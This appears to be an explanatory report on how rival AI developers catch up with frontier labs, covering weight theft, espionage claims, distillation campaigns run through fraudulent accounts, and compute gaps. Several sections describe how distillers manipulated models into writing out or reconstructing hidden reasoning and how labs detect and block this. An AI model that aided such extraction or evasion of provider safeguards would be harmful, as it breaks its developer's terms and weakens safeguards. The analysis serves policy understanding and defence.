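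### Theft as an argument in Washington

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI when the hacker got into its forum. He then wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies, according to The New York Times. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak, a reason he considered a pretext. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American developers could barely defend themselves against amateurs and should treat their work as a national defence project. The forum intrusion is better evidence of weak security than of a threat from China, since OpenAI believed that the hacker was not working for a government.

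*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserted that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer, and argued that the government should therefore be more involved in securing their research. The claim may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the public record, and the presence of a spy on a developer's staff wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had been stolen.

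Officials used the Ding case more than any other. When prosecutors brought the first charges, Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said they illustrated how far people linked to Chinese companies would go to steal American innovation, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). After the verdict, the FBI's head of counterintelligence said that Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government, as Information Age reported in *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Seven months later, Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not even establish that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit.

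The US government continued to use the case against China after the ruling. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from the theft of trade secrets. That accusation is easier to defend than the talk of espionage, because Ding ran Zhisuan and his convictions for theft still stand.

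After the Mythos incident, David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if members of an online forum could get in, China already had. A state could plausibly have done what the forum's members did, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had. Fortune also wrote in its headline that the group had "leaked" the model, when its members had only used it.

Bloomberg published its report on Mythos on 21 April. The next day the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". One of the witnesses was Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board at the time of the forum intrusion (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

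Anthropic has argued for tougher policy without basing its case on stolen weights. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. If that is right, weight security has so far had little effect on the number of Chinese developers near the frontier. Its value would lie in preventing future theft, though a theft may already have happened without being discovered.

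### China's protective measures

China's commerce ministry objected to the October sanctions and said the country's achievements in AI came from its own research and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The Ding case does not contradict this, since nobody has shown that his files helped a Chinese developer. But the denial covers many companies over many years, and outsiders cannot verify it, just as they cannot verify the claim that China has spies in every American developer.

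In July 2026, Chinese officials were discussing whether to use the country's national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology, according to a Reuters report relayed in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). They had also met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to talk about restricting access to the most advanced Chinese models.

The talks came as the United States tightened its control over leading models and Chinese officials worried that Mythos could find weaknesses in China's networks. The reported reasons for the talks don't include the theft of a Chinese model. This is some evidence that protection on one side encourages protection on the other, although China might have taken these steps anyway as its models improved.

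On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would face restrictions on running the listed models abroad. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

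The proposal exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the controls and any law against theft would mainly protect unreleased models and unpublished methods. Under the controls, foreigners could also still use Chinese models through websites and apps. American companies and officials could still test what a released Chinese model can do, but they would find it harder to learn how its developer built it or what was coming next.

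## Learning from a rival model's answers, 2024 to 2026

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which anyone who can use the model can save. American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models with tens of millions of queries, and in 2026 the American government took up the accusation. If distillation works well enough, a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still help its rivals catch up.

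### How distillation works

Distillation starts when the developer of a weaker model, the student, sends a stronger model, the teacher, a large number of questions about some skill, such as writing software, and saves the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The request looks like ordinary work until variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

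The simplest use for the answers is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers. A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

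Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone because it shows the steps. This is one reason OpenAI hides the full reasoning from customers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a substitute for the original reasoning.

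Distillation involves a small amount of text. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, puts the dataset that DeepSeek used to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. That is roughly 16 gigabytes of text, which would take about four and a half hours to copy at one megabyte per second. A single terabyte of weights would take nearly twelve days. A limit on outgoing data that stopped someone from stealing weights would therefore not stop someone from collecting answers for distillation. Those answers also leave the data centre mixed in with the answers sent to other users.

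OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, starting in the first week of July 2026. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption, get into a database or reach stored conversations directly, so stronger weight security would not have stopped them.

### What a student learns well and badly

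When DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, the results depended heavily on the size of the student model. The students were versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
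|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA Diamond, where guessing alone would earn 25%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model could match the full range of abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size. Small distilled models also tend to be bad at recalling facts, and can do better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

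Distillation can't replace all of the training either. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, says a model normally needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task. The student's developer still has to build practice environments for this and pay for the chips.

Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That is plausible, since someone who collects answers about coding collects few refusals. But the student's developer can do its own safety training, so the danger depends largely on how careful that developer is.

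### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers, as Computer Weekly reported, and of disguising how it got access, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. Google also reported an attack that month, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

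On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, gathers the figures for all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it wanted | Accusation |
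|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks | June |

Alibaba's total covers 22 April to 5 June and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP cautions that all these figures are the provider's own allegations, are lower bounds, and cover different periods.

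Anthropic used internet addresses, request data and other technical traces to identify the companies in its February report. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

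This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, although outsiders can't check the records behind it. It provides much less information about what the companies gained.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo on 23 April that foreign companies could now release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

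In July, a week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm that K3 was made by distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In September OpenAI linked part of the campaign against its own models to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

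### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's most detailed accusation of this kind, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

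The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of queries measures how hard a company tried to copy a model, and because queries are cheap, a company might try hard for a small benefit. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little.

DeepSeek is an awkward case for the agencies because it is the most famous of the six but has the smallest total in Anthropic's figures. At Epoch AI's rough guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

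Some details of the advisory are also odd. NSA, CISA and FBI list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the rest of the document.

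The agencies make a better point when they call DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. A developer that learns from a rival's model benefits from research the rival paid for, and the developer's own accounts don't include that spending.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most direct reply after Kratsios's accusation in July. He pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a world record, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP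 theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

The joke is right that Moonshot can't have built most of K3 from Fable 5's answers in two weeks. But Moonshot might have had time for a last round of fine-tuning on them, and the advisory also accuses it of using several older Claude models.

China's commerce ministry made the same argument about dates in its first response, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET observes that the ministry was both denying the practice and calling it widespread. Both claims could be true if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distil models only in legitimate ways, but it did not explain this.

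After the advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal and neutral technique and the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but did not specify any. This was a response to a threat from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had talked in July of imposing sanctions within weeks. The ministry also said it was willing to hold the talks on AI that the two countries' leaders had agreed to. Punishing distillation could therefore lose the United States some of the cooperation that a smaller field of developers is supposed to make easier.

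American companies do not agree either. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft and others also signed, urging officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and Meta openly used distillation to train a model it released in August, so both had an interest in the outcome. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American developers had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Several experts whom Shen quotes say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

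The stronger complaint is about how the companies got access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and using fake accounts breaks its terms regardless of what the customer does with the answers.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Anthropic says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic has a stake in this claim because the company supports controls on chip exports to China, and without that explanation, the developers' fast progress would look like a sign that the controls have failed.

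Epoch AI made the most careful public attempt at an estimate in April 2026, asking whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distillation looked like the best way for developers with less compute to keep up, because it helps followers much more than leaders.

The evidence on how much distillation helps is mixed. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA Diamond but a hundred times or more on MATH, so a single benchmark is a poor guide. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guessed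 from this evidence, with little confidence, that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

A rough conversion shows what such a saving might mean in months. If better algorithms still halve the compute needed every eight months or so, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait for

8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

before it can train an equally good model. Suppose that distillation reduces the compute it needs by a factor of four. It is then short by a factor of only 2.5, and waits for

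8 × log₂ 2.5 ≈ 11 months.

On these assumptions, distillation saves the follower 16 months but still leaves it behind the leader. The factor of four is only an illustration of "several times", and the calculation leaves out the follower's own discoveries and any change in its supply of chips.

OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some of them a teacher model's exact reasoning and others only summaries. The students given the exact reasoning did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). This controlled comparison is good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but it does not show how much distillation has contributed to any Chinese model.

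The timing of China's progress suggests that distillation was not the only cause. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. It began narrowing more than a year before the earliest campaign in the advisory, and it widened in a year when the agencies say more Chinese companies were starting to distil American models. But Chinese developers may have distilled earlier models undetected, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a developer's progress came from distillation.

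Commentators disagree about how much Kimi K3 owes to distillation. It came close to American models on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in mathematics and in a British test of hacking ability. The Decoder thought this unevenness could be a sign of distillation, though Moonshot might simply have put less work into those skills. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, told The Information that K3 cast doubt on the idea that Chinese developers advance just by learning from American models. K3 had topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story", since the model was also very large and its overall score was in line with the existing Chinese trend.

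Distillation probably brings followers considerably closer to the frontier, but their progress after that depends on their own research and compute. Bessent said in September that the Chinese could "never get ahead" because they distilled American models, according to ABC News. That would be true of a developer that did nothing but distill. However, a model trained on a rival's answers can improve further by trial and error, and Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later.

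### Defences, and what they cost other users

Developers look for accounts that behave alike, ask repetitive questions about one skill, or use a model far more than a normal customer would. Banning these accounts helps only briefly. Just Security reports that new accounts took the place of those Anthropic banned within hours of the bans, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this much harder to stop than direct queries.

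Stricter checks on new customers also affect legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. Independent researchers who study a model's faults use some of the same routes, so checks that keep out distillers may also reduce outside scrutiny.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. But distillers are rare, so most of the accounts flagged could be honest. Suppose, using invented rates, that one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, who would have no easy way to tell that their answers had been altered.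 A developer could reduce these errors by looking for groups of accounts instead of single ones. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make answers worse for legitimate customers.

Hiding a model's reasoning is the defence with the clearest results. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents it as a safety measure, partly because stolen reasoning could pass on hacking skills. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

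O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it. When an AI agent works alone for a long time, its reasoning is often where a user can first see that it has gone wrong. Without it, the user might notice only after the agent has deleted something. OpenAI can still read the reasoning, so this defence moves the ability to supervise a model from its users to its developer. This is a concrete example for people who worry that protection against theft will hide developers' conduct.

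### Selling a model or holding it back

When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can buy the model's answers and use them as training data. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, a rival would pay $60,000 for 4 billion tokens. The developer can't charge rivals what the data is worth, because a price high enough to pay for the research behind the answers would drive away its other customers.

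The developer could instead keep its best model for internal use, or sell it only to selected customers. Epoch AI thinks this would make it hard for developers with little compute to keep up through distillation. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that distillers start as soon as a model goes on sale. If Anthropic had held that model back for six months, MiniMax would have had to wait that long for its answers.

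One developer acting alone would achieve much less, because distillers can turn to whichever competitor near the frontier protects its models least. The advisory describes companies collecting answers from four American model families at once. If Anthropic withheld its best model while OpenAI and Google sold models that were nearly as good, it would lose sales without depriving its Chinese rivals of much. Anyone can also distil open-weight models without asking, so holding models back protects only their advantage over the best open one.

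If all the leading developers held their models back, fewer organisations would probably stay close to them. Those with little compute would fall behind first, while a state or company with plenty of chips could still train its own models. The leaders would have a longer lead, which they could use for safety work. But a head start would also be worth more to each of them, which in Gan's model makes developers race harder. Mutual restraint would also be harder to maintain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company can test a rival's product but not a model the rival uses only internally.

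Distillation adds more to the number of close followers than to the number of organisations that hold a frontier model, because it doesn't give anyone a copy of one. Followers can then let many more organisations hold a model that is nearly as good by publishing their own weights. Moonshot published K3's weights within weeks of announcing it, and any organisation with enough chips can now run it without sending queries to an American company.

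## How DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI caught up without known weight theft

DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI did not exist at the start of 2023. Each has since trained models that were among or close to the most capable at the time, and nobody has shown publicly that any of them stole a rival's weights. Distillation probably helped, but all three also needed chips, the money to pay for them, and people who knew how to train a large model.

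### xAI's money, chips and staff

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, some of whom came from the companies it hoped to catch. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, had worked at Google DeepMind, and Kyle Kosic had worked at OpenAI. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, that November. By then it had raised about $135 million, roughly what RAND's figures suggest one frontier model cost to train at the time.

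xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, and about $10 billion, half of it debt, in mid-2025. The money helped pay for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built in 122 days. According to Epoch AI, Colossus had the computing performance of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, more than any other AI data centre in the world, and of 200,000 in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3.

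SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In the prospectus for its later public share sale, SpaceX (2026) told investors that Grok had reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. This is only one benchmark, and SpaceX had a reason to present Grok favorably because it was selling shares. Musk also testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Still, a new company was able to become a frontier developer with about two years and $20 billion.

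xAI caught up but did not take the lead. Epoch AI thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, and Kosic had returned to OpenAI long before that. SpaceX kept building, and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings for its AI business in the first quarter of 2026.

SpaceX now rents much of this capacity to a competitor, Anthropic, which has used all of the original site since May, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and its larger successor, Colossus 2. Owning the world's largest AI data centre did not give SpaceX the best model, and a company with better models could rent space in it.

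### DeepSeek's methods and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, a month later.

V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that Google researchers had described in 2017. Much of the network consists of many small parts, called experts, and each token of text passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight in use per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about

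6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A model of the same size that used every weight for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute, though it would probably also have learned more.

DeepSeek had itself published another of V3's methods, multi-head latent attention, in May 2024. A language model keeps a record of the text so far, which it consults for each new token and which takes up a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses this record, making the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

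To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO that it had published in February 2024. Older methods usually train a second large model to estimate how well the first one is likely to do. GRPO avoids this by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

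Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. It guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 imitated, took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative.

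Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, tested models on the benchmarks people cared about when each model was released. On a scale where the best result on each benchmark counts as 100, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek's R1 was 12 points behind OpenAI's o1 on a harder set of benchmarks. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, so it was less of a rival than its fame suggested.

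The $5.6 million that newspapers quoted as the cost of V3 comes from DeepSeek's technical report, which multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each. DeepSeek later said that the further training that produced R1 cost another $294,000.

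Experiments are probably the largest cost left out of the $5.6 million figure. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that even MiniMax and Z.AI, which have far less compute than the American leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. So $5.6 million is roughly what V3 would cost someone who already knew exactly how to build it. The difference between that and DeepSeek's full spending is a fair measure of what algorithmic secrets are worth to a thief. DeepSeek published most of its methods, so nobody had to steal them.

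### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model released so far. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the company built it, and much of the design came from public research. K3 is a mixture of 896 experts that uses 16 at a time. It combines Moonshot's own form of attention with a modified version of DeepSeek's. Its training method extends Muon, which an independent researcher had published in 2024.

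Moonshot says that changes to design, data and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If the compute needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, a year of progress should reduce it by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Moonshot's gain is therefore about what an ordinary year of research would produce, and can be explained without access to anyone's secrets.

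Moonshot admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Those benchmarks included no serious mathematics and nothing on biology or hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 also suspected that American developers had stronger unreleased models, which would put K3 further behind than any public comparison could show.

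On 27 July Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and three of the tools it had used in training (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The licence lets other people modify the model.

K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%. Moonshot was a follower, yet it gave up some capability for safety, which is not what one would expect from the weakest-link argument. But the precaution was small compared with the increase in danger from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and nobody can withdraw the weights.

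### Which routes security could narrow

Of the ways these developers caught up, hiring is the one that security could limit most. xAI began with people who had learned their skills at its rivals. Trade-secret law can protect specific secrets, even ones that departing staff have only memorised, but not their general skill and knowledge. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A developer there can still limit what each person knows, so that anyone who leaves takes only part of a method to a rival. This would slow the developer's own research, because people find it harder to improve work they can't discuss.

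Restricting staff from changing employers would also protect followers, because the richest companies would find it harder to hire away their researchers. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions, and that the leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

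Security can prevent future publications, but it can't withdraw methods like the transformer and the mixture of experts, which have both been public since 2017. Even if American developers stopped publishing, new research would still come out because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish too. Leading companies read their papers, so the exchange helps both sides.

Independent rediscovery is even harder to prevent. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users when it released a preview in September 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later. OpenAI had shown that a model could improve by thinking for longer, so other developers knew what to try, much as Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could work. Epoch AI gives an example from biology: a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months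 of its release. Cloutier and colleagues find that since 2022, one company has repeatedly jumped ahead and the others have then worked out how it did so.

A developer could delay its rivals by keeping its best model off the market, since they can't try to reproduce an ability they don't know about. Selling the model but keeping the method secret would delay them less, though they would still have to find out which of many possible approaches works and then spend perhaps three months on a training run. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute, since leaders can copy too.

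Anyone can start from an open-weight model and skip the most expensive part of training. In June 2026, a team led by Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, said it had done this by adjusting all 1.6 trillion weights of a DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). It used about 1,000 of Huawei's own chips, a tiny cluster by the standards of frontier training. Security at closed developers does not affect this route. The route gives many groups capable models but produces few frontier developers, because those who take it depend on someone else to train the next base model.

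Security doesn't stop a rival from buying or renting compute either. But governments can limit chip sales, and data centre owners can refuse tenants. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their compute agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, which is also a frontier developer, could take away a large part of Anthropic's compute. Renting also makes weights harder to secure, because Anthropic has to run its models on a competitor's machines.

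### The compute gap between the United States and China

Satellite pictures show a gap similar to Anthropic's tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.AI in compute spending. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were likely inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model.

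The table compares Horinger with the two Colossus sites, using Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its *Colossus 2* (2026) and its page on Colossus 1.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Share of Colossus 2's compute | 7% | 25% | 100% |

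The estimate for Horinger is uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Even the top of that range would not change the comparison much. Per unit of compute, Horinger's electricity use and construction cost are both about two and a half times those of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so the cost and the supply of chips matter more.

Since Colossus 1 opened, the compute at the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it takes

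7 × log₂(1,112/81) ≈ 26 months

to go from a site like Horinger to one like Colossus 2. Horinger has less compute today than xAI had in Memphis in September 2024. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million a year before that.

Chinese developers use Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, and rent compute through the cloud. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. Huawei can't easily make up for any shortfall in Western chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The main bottleneck at present is fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even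 if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

American chip exports could close the gap faster than Huawei could. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 sites like Horinger.

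### Whether theft or compute sets the limit

On the public evidence, compute and the money to buy it limit the number of frontier developers, and theft has had little effect on that number. Perfect weight security from 2023 onwards would not have blocked any known step in the rise of these three companies, though tighter control of secrets and staff might have delayed xAI. Entry has since become much more expensive. xAI's site was the largest in the world in 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would equal 9% of Colossus 2's capacity, and few organisations can spend $36 billion on a single data centre.

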